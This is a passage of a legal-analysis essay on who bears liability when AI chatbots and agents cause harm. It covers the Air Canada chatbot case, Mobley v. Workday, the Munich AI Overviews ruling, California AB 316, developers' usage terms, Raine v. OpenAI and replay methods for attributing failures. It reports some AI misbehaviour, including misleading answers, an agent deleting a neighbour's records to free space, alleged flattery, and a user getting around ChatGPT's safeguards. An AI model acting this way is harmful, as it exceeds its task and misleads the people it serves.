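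More rulings on chatbots are likely. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, when more than 20 other suits were pending against the company (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states sued in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These cases could settle whether a chatbot is a product. They are much less likely to clarify section 5, because OpenAI both trained the models and runs ChatGPT, so there is no separate integrator to blame.

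### A hiring tool as the employer's agent

Section 5 covers harm to people and property, so it does not help an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects. *Mobley v. Workday* reaches the tool's vendor through discrimination law instead. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and alleges that every application was rejected, one of them less than an hour after he submitted it at 12:55 a.m.

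Workday replied that it only sold software. But the federal laws against employment discrimination also cover "any agent" of an employer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The court applied this rule even though software did the rejecting. It relied on the allegation that Workday's tools took part in the decision and did not just apply the employers' criteria by rote. The court rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that Workday found workers for employers.

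At the hearing, the judge had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The agency theory closes that gap, which could arise wherever one company makes the choices behind a decision that another company issues.

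This too was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue their age claims together. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

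Workday now argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, that recruiters make the decisions, and that a court could therefore judge agency only job by job. It adds that the applicants' declarations describe the same results at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments. If the judge accepts them, applicants may have to prove their cases employer by employer, which few could afford.

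Even a complete victory for Mobley would not necessarily make the developer of a general-purpose model liable. Employers delegate the task of rejecting applicants to the vendor of the hiring tool, but they delegate nothing to a company that only licensed a model to that vendor, and they may not know its name.

### The wood chipper in Tennessee

If the assistant counts as a product, the software firm is the obvious defendant, because it designed the finished product. The customer's claim against the model's developer is harder and would depend on how the court understood the missing warning.

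The developer would compare itself to Komatsu, arguing that its model gives the warning by default, just as each press came with a light curtain, and that someone else's design removed the protection. The comparison fails because the press line could not run with the curtain on, while the assistant could have given the warning and still kept to two sentences. Nobody switched the warning off, so a defect in the model is at least arguable. Only a prompt that forbade warnings would put the developer in Komatsu's position.

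The participation route applies only if the developer helped to design the assistant. Supplying the model over the internet with standard documentation should not be enough, unless other courts follow *Garcia* on cloud services. The answer would be different if one of the developer's engineers had recommended the two-sentence limit to the software firm.

Liability also depends heavily on what the developer told the firm. A general notice that the model can make mistakes is far less specific than DuPont's letter, which identified both the use and the way the material would fail. A notice that strict length limits can remove safety warnings would be much more like that letter. The firm would then have known about the danger when it released the assistant, and the developer would have a good intermediary defence, provided that the firm had enough expertise to act on the notice. US law therefore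 gives developers a reason to disclose the kind of weakness that the EU's minimum list for model documentation leaves out. If the developer knew about the problem and told nobody, the customer's best argument would be the dissent in the Teflon case.

The Teflon patients got nothing from either company through these claims, because Vitek, which made the finished product, was bankrupt and DuPont's material was not defective. Similarly, if the software firm were insolvent and the model were not defective, the customer could seek compensation only from the retailer. Some states exempt businesses that merely sell a product from strict liability, so the customer might have to argue that the retailer is responsible for what its own chatbot told people.

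## Can a deployer defend itself by saying the AI acted on its own?

A retailer sued by the customer might argue that the mistake was the assistant's, not its own. The retailer's managers didn't write the dangerous answer and may not know how the model produced it. Courts have been largely unreceptive to this argument, though a deployer whose argument fails does not always have to pay.

### A refund for a bereavement flight

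The best-known case is the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the answer linked to a page with a rule that did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and Air Canada refused the refund. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

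Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". People often quote that phrase as the airline's own, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

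The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. The airline hadn't explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

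Rivers did not have to ask whose model it was, because the claim was about the care Air Canada took over its own website. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

The decision is a limited precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada defended itself badly, relying at one point on contract terms that it didn't produce. A deployer would have a better defence if it could show that it tested its chatbot sensibly and corrected errors promptly, but it would then be arguing that it took reasonable care, not that the chatbot acted alone.

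### Google's summary of a publisher

A German court has rejected a similar defence from Google, a much larger company. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a certain publisher. Anyone who ran that search saw an AI Overview, a summary written by AI, that began with "Yes" and connected the publisher to subscription traps. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher. Two related publishing companies complained to Google on 2 February, but a similar summary still appeared on 10 February. The companies asked the Munich regional court for an interim injunction, not damages (LG München I, 2026).

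The court granted most of the injunction on 28 May, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling made international news only in June, when the broadcaster DW published *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Google plans to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. No higher court appears to have decided the appeal yet.

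PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* recounts that German courts had for about two decades treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they list. A search engine had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. LG München I held that the AI summary was Google's own content because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages for claims they had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody might have been answerable for the others.

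Google replied that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court agreed that users could check, but held that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German press law already applies this rule to front pages, because many people read only the headline. The court added that a summary would lose much of its usefulness if users had to verify every link.

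By the same reasoning, a retailer would not escape liability by putting a link to the chipper's manual under its assistant's answer. A customer whose machine is jammed has little reason to open the manual after getting a fluent answer. A prominent warning might help the retailer more, since the court also noted that Google's summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

### Why the company on the screen counts as the author

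In German law, whether a company has adopted content as its own depends on how a reasonable average user would see it. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, once a court treats AI output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text. A customer who opens a chat window with the garden retailer's branding will assume that the shop is answering. The retailer chose to offer the assistant and could compare its answers with the manual, just as Google could compare the summary with its sources.

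But the Munich court held Google responsible partly because only Google could influence the algorithms, and a retailer using a licensed assistant has no such control. The ruling is therefore weaker authority against the retailer than against a company that runs its own model. It also concerned an order to stop, which doesn't require fault in German law, whereas a customer who sues a retailer for negligence has to prove fault.

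Control was also decisive in a Munich copyright judgment from November 2025 between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the operators of a language model are liable for infringing output because they control the act. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who only enters a simple prompt. On that reasoning, the wood chipper customer, who asked a plain question, would not be responsible for the answer. It is less clear who would be responsible if an integrator's system prompt had provoked it. The judgment is under appeal.

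In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He reasons that if a company were responsible for its employees' mistakes but not its software's, it would have a reason to replace employees with software even where the software was worse.

That is a good reason to reject the defence, but comparing a chatbot with an employee leads to a stricter rule than the one in *Moffatt*. Air Canada was liable because it had not been careful. Under the employee rule, the garden retailer might have to pay even if it had tested the assistant thoroughly.

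### What California has ruled out

California has barred this defence by statute. *AB 316* added *section 1714.46* to the state's Civil Code, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026. The section applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it would cover the model's developer, the software firm and the retailer. None of them may argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

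The law doesn't create a new claim, so the customer must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. It also leaves other defences intact, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Defendants may still present evidence of other parties' fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. If the wood chipper accident had happened in California, the retailer's arguments would probably fare as follows:

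| The retailer's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant decided by itself to leave out the warning | No |
| The customer had read the warning on the machine and would have reached in anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| No reasonable shop could have foreseen that a length limit would remove the warning | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The developer trained a model that drops essential warnings | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |

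The third argument, that nobody could have known the model would do this, can sound much like the first, that the model did it by itself. But a court can test the third by asking what the retailer knew, which questions it tried before launch and what other shops do, while the first gives the court nothing about the retailer's conduct to examine. AB 316 will probably change how defendants argue more often than it changes the outcome of a case.

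The law also doesn't settle disputes between the companies. The retailer can blame the developer's training, and the developer can blame whoever added the two-sentence limit.

### Where the blame goes when people can't blame the AI

A statute can stop a lawyer from blaming the AI, but jurors may still blame it privately. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and gave each person two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system deletes a neighbour's business records to free up space on their shared server.

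Participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them began with identical answers about an editor who uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers. They then moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

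| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the other three, roughly keeping their proportions. The third reduced the company's share and blamed the author and the editor much more.

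Participants had assigned the AI some blame in 97 answers, and in 71 of these (73%) they moved some of it to the victim, the user or both. This figure includes people like the second participant, so it shows a problem only if the company should take all of the AI's blame. The stricter measure counts only answers in which the victim or user gained more than a proportional share, which happened in 26 of 95 (27%), or about 7% of all valid answers in the experiment. Some of those participants may also have simply changed their minds, since there was no comparison group that divided the fault twice without being told that the AI couldn't bear any.

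If the law treated the AI like an employee, the AI's share of the fault would automatically be assigned to the company. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer liable for the whole loss.

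Participants in the experiment rarely adjusted their findings of fault once they knew how those findings would affect payment. Among those who learned a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly, because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to make a company with money pay. Joint and several liability would help a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

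Real juries could behave differently because they hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with one another, whereas each of these participants read a one-paragraph story alone. The participants also all had at least a bachelor's degree and experience of online studies. The results are reasonable evidence that some people blame the AI and later pass that blame to the victim or user, but weak evidence of how often a jury would do so.

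They also can't show how jurors would divide blame between the garden retailer and the model's developer, because one company was both developer and deployer in every case. One participant reasoned that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". By that reasoning, the developer rather than the retailer might be to blame in the wood chipper case. From January 2027, a Colorado law will require courts in some discrimination cases to decide the relative fault of developers and deployers of certain automated decision systems.

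### Is this fair to a small deployer?

A garden shop has far fewer resources than Google or Air Canada. It may have one person looking after its website and no access to the model. If it must answer for whatever its assistant tells customers, it could have to pay for a weakness it had no realistic way to find.

How often that would happen depends on the weakness. Fifteen questions may be enough to catch a common fault, but if a fault appears in only 1 in 5,000 answers, the shop would need to ask about 15,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The shop could also miss a fault introduced by an overnight model update.

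Negligence law already accounts for this objection. A shop that took reasonable care and still missed the fault should win under the test in *Moffatt*, and AB 316 lets it argue that the failure was unforeseeable. The objection is more serious where liability is strict, for instance when a shop's branding makes it a manufacturer under the EU directive.

One reply is that the shop chose how to use the assistant. It could have limited the assistant to prices and opening hours, but it let the public ask about repairs, hoping to profit. The customer had no part in that choice and was even less able than the shop to discover the weakness. This seems a good reason for the shop to bear the loss rather than the customer. It is a much weaker reason for the shop to bear it rather than the developer, because a shop can choose to answer repair questions without choosing to have warnings left out.

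A more lenient rule would make the shop responsible only after someone had complained. LG München I left open whether a duty to check AI output might begin with a complaint, since the publishers had already made one. Such a rule protects reputations fairly well, because a false summary does more harm the longer it stays online, but it works badly for the wood chipper, where the first person to discover the fault may be the one who is injured.

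The other reply is that the shop can pay the customer and then seek recourse from whoever caused the weakness. That would be fair if recourse were reliable, but the EU directive allows it only in some cases, and a contract may block other claims. Nguyen and colleagues would let contracts largely determine how deployers and developers divide liability, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Their example is Microsoft's use of an OpenAI model, but a garden shop will more often have to accept its supplier's standard terms.

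## Can a usage policy or contract move the responsibility?

The software firm behind the wood chipper assistant also had to accept the model developer's standard terms. These usually consist of a usage policy, which sets out what the developer's customers and their users may do with the model, and a commercial contract, which divides the costs if something goes wrong. Together they can make the software firm pay for an accident that the model partly caused. They generally can't take away the injured customer's claim, because the customer never agreed to them. They may still be useful evidence in the customer's case, since a rule against a particular use suggests that the developer expected someone to try it.

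### What developers forbid and require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. It begins with a long list of prohibited uses, such as writing malware, designing weapons, promoting self-harm and suggesting whom the police should arrest. It allows other sensitive uses with conditions. A business that uses Claude to rank job applicants, adjust a patient's medication or decide on a loan must have a qualified person review the output before anyone relies on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the output and remains responsible for it. The business must also tell the person affected that it used AI, though it doesn't have to name the model.

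An earlier Anthropic update had limited these conditions to outputs that consumers see. The new wording matters for hiring because applicants rarely see the rankings used to reject them.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain similar rules. Customers may not automate high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, credit and medicine without human review. They also may not offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

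For models that control dangerous equipment, Anthropic also requires that limits on speed, force or temperature come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model. The simulated bank lacked this precaution, since its transfer limit existed only in words.

None of these rules would have prevented the wood chipper accident. Repair advice is not on Anthropic's list of sensitive areas, it doesn't normally require a licence, and the assistant controlled no machinery. Both policies mainly address deliberate misuse and a few sensitive kinds of decision, and both allow a garden shop to answer questions about its machines.

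Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, operators (businesses that build on the company's models) take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms when they accept the usage policy. But the constitution also says Claude should give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. Training Claude to do this is Anthropic's task, so the company would find it harder to argue that a missing warning was entirely the operator's responsibility.

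### Where the standard terms put the loss

Developers' terms leave customers to judge whether a model suits their products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for evaluating the outputs and deciding whether a person should review them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for the same evaluation. Meta uses almost the same words in its licence for Llama 3.2, a family of models whose weights other firms can download and run.

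This is partly reasonable, because only the software firm has the finished product to test. But these clauses don't specify any tests, and a hosted model can change after the firm has tested it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires notice of an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. An update that made short answers less safe might not require notice.

The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's costs if an outsider sues it.

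| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Meta (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the developer owes the customer under the general limit | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Nothing |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Those related to its inputs or data, or to prohibited uses | Those related to its application or content, or to a breach of the agreement | Any related to its use or distribution of the model |

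The liability limits in the Anthropic and OpenAI terms don't apply to indemnities. A customer's promise to cover injury claims is therefore unlimited. The developer's promise is also unlimited, but it covers only matters such as copyright.

Suppose the software firm pays its developer €200 a month under terms like OpenAI's from 2025, so the cap is 12 × €200 = €2,400. The injured customer wins €80,000. Leaving out the retailer and legal costs, and assuming that the terms are enforceable, the companies end up paying:

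| Who pays the customer first | Software firm's final cost | Developer's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm | At least €77,600 | At most €2,400 |
| The developer | €80,000 | €0 |

The software firm bears nearly the whole loss, even if a court would have attributed half of it to the model. The firm might not even recover the €2,400, because the terms exclude indirect losses and the developer could argue that compensation paid to someone else is an indirect loss.

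Anthropic's indemnity is narrower than OpenAI's 2025 clause, which covers any claim related to the customer's application. In Anthropic's agreement, "Inputs" include everything the customer and its users send to the model, so a claim about the injured hand arguably relates to both the two-sentence limit and the question about the chipper. But the indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement, and the two companies could dispute whether supplying a defective model counts as either. OpenAI's clause has no such exception.

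ConductAtlas records that a newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and its summary of the current terms still lists the 12-month cap and compulsory arbitration. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend the company's indemnity to copyright and similar claims about a model's output, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. That condition gives customers a reason to keep the features on, but the indemnity does not cover an injured hand even if they do.

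A court might refuse to enforce some of these terms. For example, Wagner doubted that German courts would uphold a waiver of recourse in standard terms. But Anthropic's contract with European customers is subject to Irish law and requires arbitration in Dublin, so a German court might never consider the question. A large company may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small software firm probably can't.

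The retailer has no contract with the developer. If the retailer pays the customer and the developer is also liable, the cap in the software firm's contract doesn't limit what the retailer can recover from the developer. The developer can then try to recover that cost from the software firm under the indemnity. If the software firm is insolvent, the indemnity is worth little, and the developer has to bear its share.

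### The customer who agreed to nothing

Article 15 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), prevents contracts and national law from limiting or excluding a company's liability to an injured person under the Directive. This applies to both the agreement between the software firm and the developer and any disclaimer the customer accepted in the chat window. In the United States, section 18 of the Restatement (Third) takes a similar position on sellers' disclaimers of liability for harm to people from new products.

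Article 15 protects only claims that the Directive allows, so it doesn't help a wrongly rejected job applicant or a company whose database an AI agent has deleted. The company may also have accepted a liability cap in its own contract with the agent's supplier.

A notice that doesn't exclude liability can still reduce the damages. Anthropic requires business customers to tell their users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them, because they may be false or incomplete. The retailer could argue that a customer who ignored this notice was partly at fault, and a court that agreed could reduce the award.

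That argument seems weak, because a reader can't tell from such a general notice that a step is missing. A fixed line under every repair answer, "Switch off and unplug the machine before opening it," would help the retailer much more, mainly because it would probably have prevented the accident.

### Forbidding a use while advertising it

A company can also use its terms to try to avoid regulation, for instance by banning the use of its assistant for recruitment so that it doesn't count as high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would limit this tactic. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that promotional material and technical documents can outweigh a ban in the contract. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) says the vendor's own examples can too.

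Suppose a vendor's terms prohibit using its assistant for recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager using it to compare CVs. Under the draft, the ban would probably fail. The ban would be more convincing if the vendor also kept recruitment out of its advertising, examples and sales presentations. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, but doesn't appear to have adopted a final text.

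The current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI allow use in hiring with human review, and under the draft, human review doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. For a finished assistant such as ChatGPT, a rule about how to use it in hiring is therefore poor evidence that hiring is outside its intended purpose, and may even suggest that hiring is part of that purpose. The argument is weaker for a model supplied without an application, because the high-risk category covers systems rather than models.

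The medical case is less clear. OpenAI's service terms exclude diagnosing and treating patients from the intended uses of its services, but they also instruct ChatGPT for Healthcare customers to exercise professional judgement when making decisions about patients. These provisions can be consistent, since a hospital could use the product to summarise research. But an authority following the draft would have to examine how OpenAI presents and sells the product, not just the exclusion.

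The draft's approach seems right. If a ban in the terms were enough, a company that banned use for hiring in its terms but advertised it anyway would have fewer duties than one that openly allowed it and required a human reviewer. However, the AI Act separately releases a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use from the duty to help a company that takes over its role, so an exclusion can still have some value.

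### The terms-of-use defence in *Raine*

OpenAI has already relied on its terms in a case about a death, *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in California that August. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, OpenAI attributed the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). The company cited terms that prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI's lawyers said the model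 had directed Raine to sources of support more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its warnings.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its safety and tendency to flatter.

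Parts of OpenAI's defence conflict, because a company that specifically forbids using its product for self-harm can't easily claim that such use was unforeseeable. The rule may show that OpenAI warned users, but it also shows that the company knew about the danger and needed suitable safeguards. The argument that Raine deliberately got around those safeguards is stronger, because it concerns what caused the harm and would matter even if he had never accepted any terms. A jury could still find that the safeguards should have been harder to get around, especially for a teenager.

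No court appears to have ruled on this defence. A California court has agreed to coordinate the case with other product liability cases about ChatGPT, although Raine's father objected. The court recommended San Francisco for the joint proceedings and ordered a pause until the cases had a judge.

OpenAI also relied on its terms in a privacy case in August 2026, arguing that the user had consented to terms under which it might disclose prompts to others (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). Accepted terms are more relevant in a privacy case than in an injury case, because consent can make it lawful to share someone's data, but accepting a chatbot's terms doesn't mean agreeing to be injured by it.

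Breaking the terms should also count for more when a business does it. Suppose a clinic builds an assistant that adjusts patients' medication without the review by a qualified person that the model's developer requires. The clinic agreed to a specific precaution, could have taken it, and exposed other people to risk by skipping it. That is good evidence that the clinic should bear much of the loss, though its agreement with the developer doesn't bind an injured patient. Raine was an individual user with no staff to review the answers. He was also one of the people the rules on teenagers and self-harm should have protected.

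The garden retailer falls between the two. It is a business, but it broke no rule, and a general clause about suitability cannot replace a warning as specific as DuPont's.

### How far developers enforce their policies

OpenAI used to review applications before their release. The history at the end of its usage policies shows that in October 2022 it stopped making firms wait for approval, and the following month it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Anthropic also monitors use, and can warn customers or slow, suspend or terminate their access. Its commercial terms require customers to answer reasonable questions about what they are doing.

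The developer of a hosted model processes every prompt and answer, so it can search for requests to write malware or build weapons. The conditions for sensitive uses are much harder to check, because the model's logs don't show whether a doctor reviewed an answer before a patient received it, or whether an employer told applicants about the AI. Monitoring for forbidden uses would also have missed the wood chipper problem, because neither the customer's question nor the two-sentence limit broke any rule.

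Developers publish some information about enforcement, but much of it concerns deliberate abuse such as fraud and hacking. Neither company's usage policy gives the number of businesses that lost access for skipping a human review. The requirement alone is therefore weak evidence that customers follow it.

Even when a developer detects a violation, closing the account may not be enough. The law firm Edelson PC, which represents families affected by the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account months earlier and that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm. According to the firm, OpenAI banned the account without telling the police, and the shooter opened another. Edelson PC (2026) also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that its chief executive, Sam Altman,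 has apologised.

Monitoring can also create evidence against the developer. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans. That argument is harder to make if a developer's staff have read a user's messages and discussed the danger. But a developer that chooses not to monitor to avoid this risk has little basis for claiming that its usage policy protects anyone.

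Contracts can also make it harder to warn other customers. Under Anthropic's terms, prompts and answers are the customer's confidential information, so Anthropic could not simply send the garden assistant's system prompt to a pharmacy whose chatbot had the same fault. But the terms let Anthropic use any feedback a customer volunteers, so a report from the software firm would make it easier to investigate the problem and warn others.

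### When the firm runs its own copy

These forms of enforcement mostly disappear once a firm downloads a model's weights. The Llama 3 licence, quoted by ConductAtlas, requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. But if the software firm runs the model on its own computers, Meta doesn't receive its prompts and can't suspend its access. Meta could try to enforce the licence in court, but it would first have to find out about the violation.

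Meta's terms nevertheless shift more of the loss to users than the terms for hosted models do. The Llama 3.2 licence excludes Meta's liability under any legal theory, expressly including product liability. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause that requires users to indemnify Meta against any third party's claim related to their use of the model. In the EU, Article 15 would prevent the exclusion from defeating an injured person's claim under the Directive, if the Directive covers the model. That could depend on whether Meta supplied the model as part of a commercial activity, which may be disputed.

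The software firm's control over the model is a better reason than the licence for making the firm responsible for more. The firm chooses which version to run, controls any further training, can refuse updates, and is the only company that can read the logs. It should therefore be responsible for weaknesses that it introduced or could reasonably have found. This reasoning is much less convincing for a rare fault already in the weights when the firm downloaded them, particularly if the developer knew about it and said nothing.

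## How can it be shown whose choice caused a failure?

A fault already in a model's weights and a fault that a customer's prompt introduced can produce the same bad answer. Suppose the retailer wrote the wood chipper assistant's prompt, including the two-sentence limit, and has saved the conversation in which the warning was missing. The developer blames the limit and the retailer blames the model, and the conversation fits both explanations. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who labels a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. To settle the dispute, an investigator has to run the case again with something changed.

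### Saving the case before anyone repairs it

The software firm will want to fix the assistant the same afternoon, and for the sake of other customers it should. But it first needs to save a copy of everything that shaped the answer:

- the exact version of the model
- the whole prompt, including earlier messages, in the original order
- any passages the assistant retrieved from manuals
- any tool calls and their results
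- the settings, such as the temperature (which controls how much the model's choice of words varies) and the random seed

Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for the model and for each component around it, such as filters and the code that passes text between them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts records in a similar way, by whether the model or the surrounding software produced them. Separate logs could settle the wood chipper case immediately if they showed that the model put the warning in the third and last sentence of its answer and the software firm's code cut that sentence off.

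The saved text also has to go back in its original place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which changing only the labelled source of a false claim made models explicitly correct it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Pasting the retailer's prompt into an ordinary chat window, as if a user had typed it, would therefore be a poor test.

### Why one replay proves little

The investigator should start by running the saved case many times without changing anything. If the assistant omits the warning 30% of the time, a single replay has a 70% chance of including it, and the developer could cite that as evidence that the model works. Even five replays would all include the warning about 17% of the time.

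A hosted model's output can still vary for the same input when the temperature is set to zero. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic. Shah's tool for re-running failed agents therefore measures how often a replay matches the original. A model that runs on the investigator's own machine, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, can reproduce a run exactly.

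A replay can also be consistently wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.

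The wood chipper investigator needs to reproduce how often the assistant leaves out a warning, not its exact words. The investigator can check the replays against the assistant's logs from before the accident. If 30% of similar answers in the logs lacked a warning but only 5% of the replays do, the saved copy is probably missing something.

### Two models and two prompts

The next step is to change one element at a time. Suppose the investigator asks the customer's question 1,000 times in each of four combinations. The neutral prompt says only that the assistant works for a garden shop. The comparable model is one that the software firm could have licensed instead. The warning is missing in these shares of the answers:

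| | Neutral prompt | Retailer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable model | 1% | 4% |
| The assistant's model | 1% | 30% |

With 1,000 runs each, the margin of error is about 3 points for the 30% figure and about 1 point for the 4% figure, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Each company can quote the half of the table that suits it. The developer can point out that its model omits the warning only 1% of the time until someone adds the retailer's prompt. The retailer can reply that its prompt causes little trouble with another model. Both are right, because most of the increase appears only when the two meet:

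Total increase: 30 − 1 = 29 points

From the model alone: 1 − 1 = 0 points

From the prompt alone: 4 − 1 = 3 points

From the combination: 29 − 0 − 3 = 26 points

Anthropic reran one security incident with several models but only one set-up, so the reruns can't show how much a different set-up would have helped.

### Dividing the 29 points

One way to divide a joint effect is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the factors one by one, in every possible order, and averages what each of them contributes. Two factors have only two possible orders:

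| Order | Model adds | Prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then prompt | 0 points (1% to 1%) | 29 points (1% to 30%) |
| Prompt first, then model | 26 points (4% to 30%) | 3 points (1% to 4%) |
| Average | 13 points | 16 points |

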